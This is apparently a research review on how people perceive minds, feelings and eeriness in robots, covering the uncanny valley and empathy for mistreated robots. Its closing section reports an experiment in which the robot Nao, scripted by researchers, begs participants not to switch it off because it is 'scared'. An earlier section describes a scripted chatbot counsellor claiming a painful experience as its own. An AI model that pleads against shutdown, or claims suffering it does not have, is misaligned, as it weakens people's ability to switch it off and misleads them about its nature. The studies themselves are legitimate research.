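In three experiments by Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues (2022), 119 people watched films beside iCub, the child-sized humanoid from the InStance test. One version of the robot reacted emotionally to the films. Another behaved like a machine, ignoring the people near it and making beeping sounds, according to Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*. People became more inclined to explain iCub's behaviour by its thoughts and desires after watching with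 the emotional version, but not after watching with the mechanical one.

Both versions had iCub's body, so appearance can't explain the result. But several behaviours changed together, and testing them separately might show that attention to the person was enough and that the robot's apparent sadness or joy added nothing. Also, the study measured whether people adopted the intentional stance, which leaves open whether they thought iCub felt anything.

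A robot may not need to display emotion to produce this shift. In *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub*, Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022) had people track and detect targets together with the robot, each doing a different part of the task. Participants were more likely to see iCub as an intentional agent afterwards than before. They may have needed to think about what iCub would do next, and attributing intentions to it made that easier. But the study had no group that did the task alone, so the change could also have come from spending time near the robot or answering the questions twice.

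Tatsukawa and colleagues found, as the title of *Android Pretending to Have Similar Traits of Imagination as Humans Evokes Stronger Perceived Capacity to Feel* (2019) states, that people perceived a stronger capacity to feel in an android that pretended to imagine things as humans do. Nobody can see an act of imagination, so listeners had to rely on what the android communicated about its inner life. The researchers' use of "pretending" makes clear that they did not believe the android was imagining anything.

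Gaze also communicates, and its timing matters. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* (2025) tested how a shift of gaze affects whether people think an agent is trying to communicate, and found much the same effect for robots as for human-looking agents. Its robots had eyes shaped like human ones, whereas earlier studies that found a difference between robots and people had used robots with cruder eyes, such as Nao, whose eyes don't move. A robot could therefore seem to want something from a viewer because it looked up at the right moment, even if the rest of its face were obviously plastic.

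Unexpected ability may count for more than looks. Küster and colleagues (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube*, asked 160 people about online videos of four robots from Boston Dynamics, an American company known for machines that run and jump, and of a Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner. They suggest that surprising human-like abilities are a stronger cue to mind than human-like appearance, while appearance may do more to attract compassion. With only five robots, which differ in size, shape and fame as well as ability, this can only be a suggestion. If it is right, a robot with bare metal limbs can seem to have a mind because of what it does, and people may still save their sympathy for the one with a face. (Harm to a robot can also affect how much mind people see in it, which belongs with the evidence on empathy.)

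*A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* summarises the view of Levin and colleagues that people at first distinguish sharply between humans and machines, and start to treat them alike only on further thought, for example after a robot has surprised them. The more common view is that people see a mind at once and correct themselves later. The sorting tests with eyes fit the common view better, and the videos fit Levin's. Both could be true, since people could quickly associate eyes with feeling and just as quickly judge that the thing is a robot.

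### What the viewer brings

Different people give the same robot very different ratings. The best-known explanation is in *On Seeing Human* (2007), where Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three influences on anthropomorphism.

People know much more about being human than about what goes on in a robot, so they use what they know about humans to make sense of it. Human-like looks and movements bring that knowledge to mind more readily. People are also influenced by the wish to understand and predict things, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Supposing that a robot is "annoyed" gives a person some idea of what it will do next. The wish for company, or sociality, is another influence, so a lonely person has more reason to attribute feelings to a robot.

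Martini and colleagues collect earlier findings that support three influences on whether people see a mind in a non-human agent. People explain an agent's behaviour by its intentions when they lack a better explanation, for example because they know little about computers. Agents whose behaviour is hard to predict seem to have more of a mind. People who feel lonely and have no one else to interact with are more inclined to explain a non-human agent's behaviour by mental states.

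The theory covers features of both the robot and the person, and researchers can use it to plan experiments. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, for instance, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) varied whether a robot was humanoid and whether people believed it made its own decisions. They expected each to increase anthropomorphism.

The theory is less good at predicting what will happen when the influences conflict, because it doesn't specify how much each one counts. In the study of robot eyes, for example, people with a strong interest in new technology showed a larger drop in their automatic associations with feeling when a robot had no eyes. If such people know more about machines, the theory might predict that eyes would matter less to them. The researchers suggest that enthusiasts expect modern robots to have some capacity to feel, and that a blank face disrupts this expectation. That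 may be so, but people interested in technology don't necessarily know how a robot works, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of such knowledge.

### Pictures, videos and a robot in the room

Much of the evidence on appearance comes from people looking at robots on screens. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) tested whether two effects they had found online would hold with a robot present, in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*.

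The first online experiment tested framing, or what people are told about a robot beforehand. Researchers showed 77 people a picture of Nao with one of two descriptions, designed to convey the same facts but make the robot sound as if it had either more or less of a mind. People who read the high-mind version rated the robot's mind higher, by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

The second experiment used videos of Nao playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between poles. A "social" Nao said "we", varied its phrases, waved, nodded, looked back and forth between the player and the game, and said it really enjoyed playing. A "non-social" Nao looked only at the game and told the player they were the 27th person to play. On a scale from 1 to 5, the social robot averaged 2.39 and the non-social one 1.79. Of the 232 people who completed this survey, 170 failed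 an attention check, so the comparison includes only the remaining 62.

The team then brought 99 people into a laboratory in Uppsala to play the game with the robot. Each read one of the two descriptions and met one of the two versions of Nao. This time neither the description nor the behaviour had a significant effect. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who meet a robot in person get so many other cues that any single one matters less.

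The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that framing and behaviour influence mind perception "in Virtual but not Real-World Environments", which the data don't establish. In the laboratory, the high-mind description and the social behaviour each raised the average from 2.31 to 2.50. The 95% confidence interval for either difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the real effect could be zero or substantial. Finding a significant effect in only one setting doesn't show that the effect differs between settings. When the researchers compared the online and laboratory results directly, they found no significant difference in the effect of framing (p = 0.069) or of behaviour (p = 0.107).

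It is still reasonable to guess that the effect is smaller in person, because the behaviour made a difference of 0.6 points online, which is outside the range for the laboratory. But the laboratory participants were students rather than paid survey-takers, spent 25 minutes on the study instead of five, and played the game themselves instead of just watching. Any of these differences could also have weakened the effect.

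The non-social robot with the low-mind description averaged 2.15, while the other three combinations averaged between 2.47 and 2.54. Perhaps one cue is enough to make a robot in the room seem slightly more minded, and a second adds hardly anything. The pattern was far from statistically significant, so this is only an idea to test in another experiment. The scores also combine experience and agency, so they don't show how perceived feeling in particular changed.

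Other studies with robots in the room, including the one in which people watched films beside iCub, have found effects of behaviour. *Real-world implicit association task for studying mind perception* had people respond to a live human actor and a live Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. It analysed communicative and non-communicative actions and found significant effects on both experience and agency. A robot's behaviour therefore still has an influence when the robot is physically present, though its presence may well reduce the influence of a paragraph that people read beforehand.

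### What opening the casing removes

Opening a robot removes some of these triggers and leaves others in place. The table assumes that the robot stays switched on.

| Trigger | After someone opens the casing |
|---|---|
| Human-like skin | Gone at the opening, intact elsewhere |
| An intact face | Gone if the opening is in the head |
| Eyes and gaze | Still there, as long as the eyes stay in place and move |
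| Timing of reactions | Unchanged |
| Speech, including talk of feelings | Unchanged |
| Human-like movement and surprising abilities | Unchanged |
| The viewer's wish for company | Unchanged |
| The viewer's wish to predict the robot | Unchanged, though the parts suggest another kind of explanation |

When XPeng cut open the skin on IRON's leg, the audience could see what was inside. But the robot still walked in much the same way, and its walk was what had made it seem human.

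The effect of exposing a robot's machinery should also depend on how human the robot looked beforehand. In the morphed pictures, a mechanical head with a shell scored barely higher on perceived pain than one without, so opening a plain humanoid should make little difference. Opening an android should reduce the ratings more, especially for pain and emotion, which rose most steeply as human features appeared. These are only predictions, because participants compared different pictures and never watched one robot change. Someone who has already seen an android smile might still see a face after half of it is removed.

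A test of whether seeing a robot's machinery stops people attributing feelings to it would need to control for whether the robot is switched on. A robot opened on a workbench is often switched off as well, so it has lost its gaze, timing and speech along with its skin. If people stop seeing feelings in it, the reason may be that it no longer moves or talks, rather than that they have seen the wiring. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people an opened robot that is still running and others an intact robot that is switched off.

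## The uncanny valley and the unease at a machine that seems to feel

The features that make a robot seem able to feel can also make people uneasy. The best-known idea about this unease is the uncanny valley, a proposed drop in liking for figures that look or seem almost, but not fully, human. One explanation is that people see feelings in something they think can't have any. If so, showing them the machinery might calm them. If other explanations are right, seeing it could make the unease worse, because a human face with wires coming out of the back looks odd whether or not it seems to feel.

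### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, a professor of robotics at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the uncanny valley, or *bukimi no tani*, in a 1970 essay for an obscure Japanese journal called *Energy*. According to Kageki's *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), the English term first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt. The first translation that Mori authorised did not come out until 2012.

In that translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012) describes a graph with human likeness on the horizontal axis and people's affinity for the thing on the vertical axis. An industrial robot is near the origin, because it hardly looks human and people feel hardly any affinity for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. Affinity keeps rising until the figure is almost human, then plunges below zero before climbing to a second peak, where Mori puts a healthy person.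 He puts a realistic prosthetic hand, with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, near the bottom of the valley between the two peaks.

Mori thought that movement exaggerates the curve, making its peaks higher and its valley deeper. An industrial robot that is switched off is "just a greasy machine", but people start to feel some affinity for it when its gripper moves like a human hand. A prosthetic hand becomes eerier when its fingers move. The speed of the movement also matters. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile turned creepy when it formed at half speed.

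The prosthetic hand is also an early example of disclosure. Mori describes it as looking real at first and becoming eerie when we realise it is artificial, perhaps on shaking it and finding the grip limp, boneless and cold. A wooden hand by a carver of Buddhist statues, which nobody would mistake for a real one, produces no such feeling. So discovering that a robot is artificial should be most unpleasant when the robot is realistic enough to fool people.

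Mori offered this as a conjecture. He had no ratings and placed the points on the curve by judgement. He guessed that the eerie feeling belongs to an instinct for self-preservation, which keeps us away from nearby dangers such as corpses, but wrote that he had not yet thought deeply about it. He said nothing about whether people think the robot feels. He advised designers to aim for the first peak and accept a moderate likeness. *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (MacDorman, 2025) explains that, in Mori's view, androids can't become indistinguishable from real people, so only humanoid robots can win affinity without the risk of eeriness.

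### Kaspar's face and Kaspar's wiring

Gray and Wegner, who both worked on the 2007 survey of mind perception, connected Mori's valley to perceived feelings. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), they proposed that human-like robots unnerve people because their looks suggest experience, which people expect machines to lack. They tested this in three experiments, each asking people to rate how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

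| What people saw or read about | Average unease |
|---|---|
| The robot Kaspar from behind, with its wiring showing | 1.32 |
| Kaspar from the front, with its face showing | 1.77 |
| A powerful but otherwise normal computer | 1.22 |
| A computer that can plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| A computer that feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who cannot plan or make goals | 1.98 |
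| A man who cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

In the first experiment, 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Half saw its human-like face, and the others saw it from behind, where only its wiring and electrical components were visible. They rated their unease, whether the robot could feel pain and fear (experience), and whether it could plan and exercise self-control (agency). Perceived experience averaged 1.71 for the face and 1.30 for the wiring. Perceived agency hardly differed, at 1.87 for the face and 2.00 for the wiring.

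Gray and Wegner argue that perceived experience *mediates* the unease: the face makes people see more feeling in the robot, which then makes them uneasy. The face raised perceived experience by 0.41 points, and the published figures imply that each extra point went with between 0.3 and 0.4 points more unease. Multiplying the two gives around 0.15 points of unease that arises this way, about a third of the 0.45-point difference between the videos. Gray and Wegner found that this indirect effect was statistically significant, and claim only that experience explains the unease "at least partially". The look of Kaspar's face could itself explain the other two thirds.

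Even the third is uncertain. People rated their unease and the robot's feelings in the same sitting, so those already uneasy about Kaspar may have been more willing to say it could feel fear. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching. And two videos can't show an uncanny valley, because that requires a third, still more human figure that people like again.

Each participant saw only one side of Kaspar, either the face or the wiring, so the comparison does not test whether unease at the face survives seeing the wiring. The low ratings from behind came from people who had not seen the face, and someone who had seen it first might react differently to the wiring.

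### A frightened computer and a man who feels nothing

The second experiment removed the face. Forty-five people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer", and those told that it could feel were far more uneasy than those given either of the other two descriptions. This is much better evidence that perceived experience can cause unease, because Gray and Wegner assigned the descriptions at random and a strange appearance couldn't explain the result. But the computer was said to feel hunger and fear, and people may worry about what those feelings would make it do. Another description mentioned self-control, which sounds reassuring. Including a computer that felt only contentment would have helped separate unease about feeling itself from worry about how the computer might act.

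Later studies with written descriptions have found much the same. Grundke, Stein and Appel's *Mind-Reading Machines* summarises work by Appel and colleagues in which a robot with experience seemed eeriest, followed by one with agency and then by one that was only a tool. Another team found a similar pattern with smart speakers. Agency therefore seems to unsettle people a little. Gray and Wegner found no significant difference between the planning computer and the normal one, but with about fifteen people in each group they could easily have missed a small one.

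Gray and Wegner argue that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are uneasy when either expectation fails. Their third experiment tested this explanation with people instead of machines. Forty-four participants saw a picture of a man with one of three descriptions, and he made them more uneasy when described as unable to feel than when described as unable to plan. Gray and Wegner compare the man who can't feel to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a normal person but has no conscious experience. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* points out that their explanation also fits the unease people feel at faces with altered eyes, since those faces seem less capable of feeling too.

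One of Gray and Wegner's own checks fits poorly with the idea that people regard feeling as what machines fundamentally lack. They asked 28 people how well words for experience, such as "hunger", and words for agency, such as "self-control", describe typical computers and typical humans. Computers scored far below humans on both, by about the same amount, whereas the idea predicts a wider gap for experience. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's explicit ratings centre on agency while their deeper emotional expectations centre on experience, which is possible but hard to test with questionnaires.

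Monkeys also show the uncanny valley effect when they look at artificial monkey faces. They are unlikely to be worrying about whether machines can feel, so at least some of the effect probably has a simpler cause.

### What other explanations predict when the machinery shows

One simpler explanation for the unease is a mismatch between features, such as human-like eyes above a doll-like nose. On this account, the face is unsettling because its parts look wrong together, whether or not people see a mind in the robot. A robot that looks mechanical all over has no mismatch, so it should not bother anyone. Opening an android's skull while leaving its smiling face intact creates an obvious mismatch, which should increase the unease. Removing the whole covering should then reduce it.

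Another possibility is that people find it unpleasant to be unsure whether they are looking at a human or a machine. Exposed wiring removes that uncertainty, so the half-opened android should be less unsettling than the intact one, the opposite of what the mismatch account predicts.

Mori's idea about corpses and other dangers suggests that how a robot is opened would matter. Cutting through soft artificial skin with scissors, as XPeng did with IRON, looks more like an injury than unscrewing a metal panel does, and might disturb even people who are sure the robot feels nothing.

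Gray and Wegner's account attributes the unease to a clash between "it feels" and "it is a machine", so seeing a robot's wiring could either reduce or increase it. If the wiring stops people seeing feelings in the robot, their unease should fall. But wiring also makes it much harder to forget that the robot is a machine, so someone who still sees feelings in it might become more uneasy than before.

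Kaspar's results fit nearly all of these explanations. Seen from behind, the robot showed no face that could look mismatched, was obviously a machine and didn't seem to feel, so every explanation except perhaps Mori's predicts low unease.

### Granting a mind and taking it back

Wang, Lilienfeld and Rochat proposed in 2015 that the unease comes from losing the impression of a mind. People are quick to see faces and tend to assume that a face has a mind behind it. When they look at an android, they immediately attribute a mind to it, then notice that something is off and withdraw the attribution. The researchers call this withdrawal dehumanisation and link it to the eerie feeling. It doesn't happen with a plainly mechanical robot because people never attribute a mind to it.

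If the unease comes from having to withdraw an attribution of feeling, then seeing inside an android should unsettle people who already attribute feelings to it, but not people who see the machinery first. This would also explain why Mori's handshake is unpleasant only for someone who took the hand for a real one.

In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020) tested whether people withdraw their impression that a face is alive when they see it for longer. They showed 58 students pictures of 57 human, android and mechanical faces and asked them to rate how alive each one looked from 1 to 6. Every face appeared for a tenth of a second in the first round, half a second in the second and one second in the third. The average rating for androids fell from 3.14 to 2.44 and then 2.37, while human faces stayed at about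 5 and mechanical ones at about 1.1.

This large fall took place within half a second. However, the rounds always ran from short to long, so people had already seen each android by the time it appeared for half a second. A second study suggests that this earlier viewing affected the ratings. In it, 22 students rated greyscale versions of the faces in two sets, one unfiltered and one where the picture changed after a tenth of a second to a version that kept only fine detail. The two sets were identical in the round where faces appeared for just a tenth of a second, yet the androids averaged 3.46 in one and 2.69 in the other. If the unfiltered set came first, as the description suggests, having seen the faces before lowered the ratings by about as much as a longer look did. People may have rated the androids as less alive because they remembered which ones were fake.

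That would still be a withdrawal, but it would depend on knowledge rather than on the first moments of seeing. It may be the more interesting possibility for disclosure, since someone who learns that a face is artificial would then see it as less alive the next time they look.

When the pictures were filtered, the androids no longer seemed less alive with longer exposure, and people found them less uncanny, as the dehumanisation hypothesis predicts. But blurring a face or reducing it to outlines also hides the flaws that cause the unease on a mismatch account. Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against Gray and Wegner, arguing that seeing a mind in an android should make it look more alive over time. However, Gray and Wegner made no claim about the first second of looking, and their account could hold for the minutes that follow.

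### Telling people that a robot cannot feel

In *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) later tried to reduce the unease by changing what people believed. They also use the word "dehumanising", but for a way to reduce the unease. Before people saw a robot, they read that robots cannot feel pain, pleasure or any emotion and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits".

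In the first study, 299 Americans watched the video of Kaspar's face. Those who agreed more with statements such as "Some people deserve to be treated like animals" were slightly less uneasy about the robot and saw slightly less feeling in it. People with a general tendency to anthropomorphise saw more feeling in it and were slightly more uneasy.

In the main online experiment, 782 Americans saw either Kaspar's face or a mechanical-looking Kaspar, and half of them read the statement first. On scales from 1 to 7, the statement lowered the perceived experience of the robot with the face from 2.39 to 1.58, and lowered unease from 2.90 to 2.27. Unease at the mechanical version was about 1.8 with or without the statement, and the difference was not significant.

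The statement had the effect that Gray and Wegner would expect, but their account leaves much of the unease unexplained. After reading the statement, people saw almost as little feeling in Kaspar's face (1.58) as in its mechanical version (1.46). If perceived experience were the main source of unease, the two should have been almost equally unsettling, but the face still scored about half a point higher for unease. Perceived experience also explained little in the mediation analysis. Among people who read nothing, the face added about 1.06 points of unease, and perceived experience accounted for only 0.14 of them.

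Perceived feeling seems to have mattered more with a robot in the room. At the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, which is staffed mostly by robots, 349 guests checked in with either a humanoid or a non-humanoid receptionist. A research assistant greeted them and told half of them that robots cannot feel. Unease at the humanoid was 3.93 among guests who were not told this and 3.14 among those who were, level with unease at the non-humanoid. Without the message, the humanoid caused roughly 0.9 points more unease than the non-humanoid, and its perceived capacity to feel explained 0.40 of those points. The receptionists were very different machines, though, so other differences may have contributed.

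In both experiments, people answered the questions soon after being told, quite forcefully, what to think. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give matching answers. The hotel guests also heard the statement before they met the receptionist, so the study provides little evidence about how people react when they have already warmed to a robot and then hear that it feels nothing. If the dehumanisation hypothesis is right, that order could strongly affect the result.

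Guests who felt more uneasy were less satisfied with their receptionist (a correlation of −0.29). Those who saw more feeling in it were more uneasy (0.35) but about as satisfied as the others (0.06). The statement lowered unease at the humanoid but did not significantly change satisfaction.

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes a meta-regression, a comparison of results across many experiments, which found that a machine's appearance often had a stronger effect on eeriness than how much people thought it could feel. Describing a machine as able to feel made a negligible difference once people could also see it. The supercomputer may have been so unsettling partly because readers had only a description of it.

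### Unease at a machine that understands people

People's beliefs about the mind behind a figure can make it unsettling, even when its appearance stays the same. In a 2017 experiment by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler, people encountered virtual characters that showed empathy. According to Jang and colleagues, people found the characters eerier when they believed an autonomous AI was behind them than when they believed a human was. They judged the characters equally human-like and attractive in both cases, so mismatched features can't explain the difference.

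This supports Gray and Wegner's claim that the mind matters more than the face, but complicates their claim about which part of the mind matters. An empathic character must recognise what others feel, and the 2007 survey grouped emotion recognition with agency. People may have been uneasy at a machine that understood feelings, whether or not it had any of its own.

Grundke and colleagues found that the ability to read minds is enough to make a robot seem eerie. In two experiments, with 335 and 536 people, they described a robot called Ellix that could detect either its users' thoughts or their emotions. Participants found thought detection eerier than emotion detection, perhaps because people are used to others noticing their moods but expect their thoughts to stay private. Nobody met Ellix, so the results show what people think of the idea of such a robot. They still make it risky to treat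 unease at a clever robot as a sign that people see feelings in it.

Stein and Ohler's result also means that different disclosures could have opposite effects. Learning that a person is controlling an empathic robot should make it seem less eerie, while learning that there is no operator should make it seem eerier to someone who had assumed there was one.

### People who would rather the robot had a mind

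*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that robot minds unsettle people. In one experiment, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they could not, and then wrote about why the argument was probably true. They then saw a picture of Erica, a humanoid robot, with a note that such robots were approaching perfect human likeness.

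The videos changed people's belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds, which averaged 6.36 out of 10 after the favourable video and 3.02 after the other. Those who had heard that robots could be conscious expected to feel *more* comfortable in a shop staffed by robots like Erica (5.11 against 3.88) and in a restaurant (5.19 against 3.71). They were also more interested in having one as a companion, though their interest was still low (3.50 against 1.87). But they also felt more strongly that such robots blur the line between humans and machines (5.06 against 4.08).

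If Gray and Wegner are right, people who think a robot might be conscious should feel less comfortable with it. The two results may still be compatible, because the professor talked about conscious minds in general, while the supercomputer was described as feeling hunger and fear. The 2007 survey grouped consciousness with experience, though ratings of consciousness followed agency almost as closely. A shopper might like the idea of an assistant that is aware of her but dislike the idea of one that is afraid. Expecting to be comfortable in a shop is also different from feeling creeped out while looking at a face.

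The experiment had no group that watched a neutral video, so it is unclear whether hearing that robots could be conscious made people more comfortable or hearing that they could not made people less comfortable. If hearing that they could not lowered comfort, the experiment suggests a drawback to telling people that robots feel nothing, which the hotel study did not detect.

In another of the experiments, De Freitas and colleagues separated the effect of looks from the effect of what people were told. Some of the 204 participants saw a photograph of a real person and were told truthfully that it was a human. Others saw the same photographs but were told that they showed an advanced robot. A third group saw actual robots of the kind that people find uncanny. Comfort, calculated from the same three words that Gray and Wegner used, averaged 7.01 for the humans, 5.67 for the supposed robots and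 4.30 for the real ones. Calling a person a robot therefore lowered comfort about as much as the difference in looks between a person and an actual robot did.

The supposed robots had normal faces, so mismatched features can't explain the loss of comfort. Perceived feelings don't seem to explain it either. When 301 other people judged a pharmacy assistant in the same way, those who attributed more consciousness and more of a soul to the robot were slightly more comfortable with it. De Freitas and colleagues think people want to keep a boundary around their own species and deny robots a mind to do so.

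They also tested the effect of a late discovery. Some participants rated a shop employee believing she was human, then learned she was a robot and rated her again. Their second ratings averaged 5.53, compared with 5.67 among people who had known from the start and 6.44 for a human. Mori's handshake and the dehumanisation hypothesis both suggest that a late discovery should be worse than knowing all along. The difference here was small and far from statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a real penalty of up to about 0.7 points. Participants were also rating a shop employee in a picture, which is very different from holding a hand and discovering that it is cold, as in Mori's example.

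### A counsellor that describes its own pain

Robots and chatbots can now claim to have feelings, which may be another source of the unease. Jang and colleagues examined whether people welcome such claims more from something that looks human. They had 193 Korean students chat with a fully scripted AI counsellor called Cure. Its picture was either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless robotic device. In one version, Cure gave plain information about problems such as academic stress. In another, it relayed somebody else's painful experience. In a third, it described the painful experience as its own.

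Students rated how close they felt to Cure on a scale from 1 to 7. With the machine picture, closeness averaged 3.25 when Cure gave plain information, rose to 4.21 when it told someone else's story, and fell to 3.45 when it said it had suffered the pain itself. With the woman's photograph, the averages were 2.90, 3.35 and 4.11, so students felt closest when Cure claimed to have suffered. Trust followed a similar but weaker pattern. Students didn't find the personal stories more inappropriate with one picture than with the other.

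Jang and colleagues interpret the drop as a clash between a machine's appearance and its claim to an inner life. The results with the photograph are harder to explain with Gray and Wegner's account, because those students also knew they were talking to an AI. If that knowledge were enough to make a machine's feelings unsettling, the photograph shouldn't have helped, so appearance seems to have mattered more.

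The machine picture's peak needs confirming. The researchers removed 21 suspicious responses from the group that produced it. They had reason to, because those responses arrived in a burst and differed from the rest, but the study's most striking number is now based on only 31 people. They also measured closeness and trust, not eeriness, so students may have found the suffering machine unconvincing rather than eerie. If the pattern does hold for robots, someone who felt for an android when it spoke of its pain might find the same sentence hollow or creepy with the casing open and the wiring in view.

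## Empathy for robots that are hurt, broken or switched off

People often feel sorry for a robot when they watch somebody hurt it, although a robot that talks about its own pain may sound hollow. Researchers have filmed people strangling robots, shown volunteers photographs of knives cutting robot fingers, and programmed robots to plead for themselves. These experiments are good evidence that a robot can affect people emotionally even when they know it is a robot. They provide less evidence about whether those people believe it feels anything, because most of the researchers measured emotion or behaviour and few also asked about belief.

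### Films of people mistreating robots

Laurel Riek and colleagues (2009) showed people 30-second film clips of humans shouting at robots or pushing them. The robots ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android. *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023) reports that viewers felt sorrier for the robots that looked more human. Riek and colleagues also asked which of the robots people would save in an earthquake. Someone could choose the android without feeling sorry for it, because it costs far more than a vacuum cleaner.

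Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) recorded bodily arousal in people watching a video of somebody torturing Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. Arousal rose, and viewers expressed concern for Pleo, according to the summary by Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Arousal is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. But violence is unpleasant to watch whatever its target, so arousal alone doesn't show that people felt for Pleo.

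*Differential Facial Articulacy in Robots and Humans Elicit Different Levels of Responsiveness* (Konijn and Hoorn, 2020) tested how much a robot's face affects viewers' responses. Each of 265 people watched a one-minute video of an actress, a small robot called Alice with a flexible face, or Nao, a robot whose face doesn't move. In half of the videos somebody strangled, suffocated and slapped the figure, and in the other half somebody hugged and caressed it. Viewers rated, from 1 to 5, their own empathy and how much pain, fear or sadness they thought the figure felt.

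After the mistreatment, viewers rated the actress's negative feelings at 4.50 on average, Alice's at 3.99 and Nao's at 3.67. The robots' scores are surprisingly high, since people asked whether a robot can feel usually lean towards no. The scoring explains part of this. Two of the six statements, about pleasure and relaxation, count in reverse, so a viewer who rejected all six because robots feel nothing would score 2.33, not 1. But Nao's 3.67 is well above that. Viewers may have been describing what the video portrayed, as filmgoers do when they say a character was in pain. Konijn and Hoorn think strong emotion pushes the knowledge that "it is just a robot" into the background, but they didn't ask viewers what they believed.

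Alice's flexible face seemed to affect the pain people saw more than the empathy they felt. Alice scored 0.32 points higher than Nao on negative feelings, which was only just significant (p = 0.049), while empathy for the two robots under mistreatment differed by 0.03. But with about 44 viewers per video, the data would also fit a real difference in empathy of around a third of a point, about as large as the difference in negative feelings. Konijn and Hoorn acknowledge that Alice also looks more human than Nao in general, so the movement of her face may not be the cause.

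### Brain responses to robot pain

Several teams have looked for empathy in the brain. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2014) scanned people while they watched friendly or violent treatment of a human and of Pleo. Horstmann and colleagues report that violence against either one produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) cites what appears to be the same experiment as finding higher right limbic activity when the victim was human. Both can be true, since the same regions can respond to both victims but more strongly to the human. Konijn and Hoorn object to the conclusion that people respond to robots and humans in the same way. They point out that the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and that its human victim had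 their back to the camera, so viewers saw no suffering face.

Suzuki and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of fifteen students as they looked at photographs of a human or robot hand, taken from a first-person viewpoint. In some pictures a knife or similar object cut into a finger, and in others it lay a short distance away. The researchers focused on a brain wave called the P3, which earlier research on empathy had found to be larger for painful scenes than for harmless ones. Painful scenes increased the first half of the wave, from 350 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, only for human hands. They increased the second half, from 500 to 650 milliseconds, for both human and robot hands.

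Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people empathise with robots much as they do with humans, but more weakly at first. With fifteen student participants, they could not establish either claim. The effect of pain did not differ significantly between human and robot hands in the first half of the EEG wave (p = 0.079) or in the second (p = 0.176). They acknowledge that the first difference was not significant, but treat the lack of a significant difference in the second half as evidence that the responses are alike. The robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human one, and some trials required the students to judge whether the scene was painful. The later response may therefore reflect recognising an injury to a hand rather than empathy. When the students rated how much pain the owner of each hand would feel, the knife raised their ratings more for humans than for robots.

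A larger study of faces found the same contrast between brain responses and ratings. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 adults pictures of human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing the skin or casing, and used light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. Brain responses to human and robot pain did not differ significantly, but people rated the pain differently. The brain measure may have picked up an early reaction that people overrule when they answer a question, or it may have been too coarse to detect a difference that appeared in the ratings.

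To choose the pictures, Chin and colleagues had asked 63 people online for words describing what each figure was feeling. For robots with a needle in the face, people wrote "pain" 179 times, slightly more often than for humans (167). But the question assumed that the robot was feeling something, and people who disagreed had no obvious way to say so. The researchers deleted answers such as "NA" as invalid. "Broken" was among the ten most common words for these robots but not for the humans, so some people were describing damage. When a soft cotton swab replaced the needle, the most common word for the robots was "fear".

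### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all of them students, each spend about ten minutes with Nao, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter selected the robot's scripted replies. In a social version, Nao joked and talked about itself, and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In a functional version, it kept to the task. Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeakers unexpectedly told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half of the sessions, Nao begged them not to, saying it was "scared that it will not brighten up again".

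Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Whether Nao had been sociable beforehand had no significant effect on their choice.

The thirteen people who left Nao on did not necessarily think it was afraid. Some said that it didn't want to be switched off, or that they felt sorry for it. Others said they left it on because they had the choice, were curious whether it would carry on talking, were surprised, or worried about pressing something wrong. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants in questionnaires how alive and human-like Nao seemed, but used only the answers about how likeable it was.

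The time that people took before pressing the button is even harder to interpret. Among those who did switch Nao off, the averages were:

| | Nao pleaded | Nao was silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a social conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| After a functional conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

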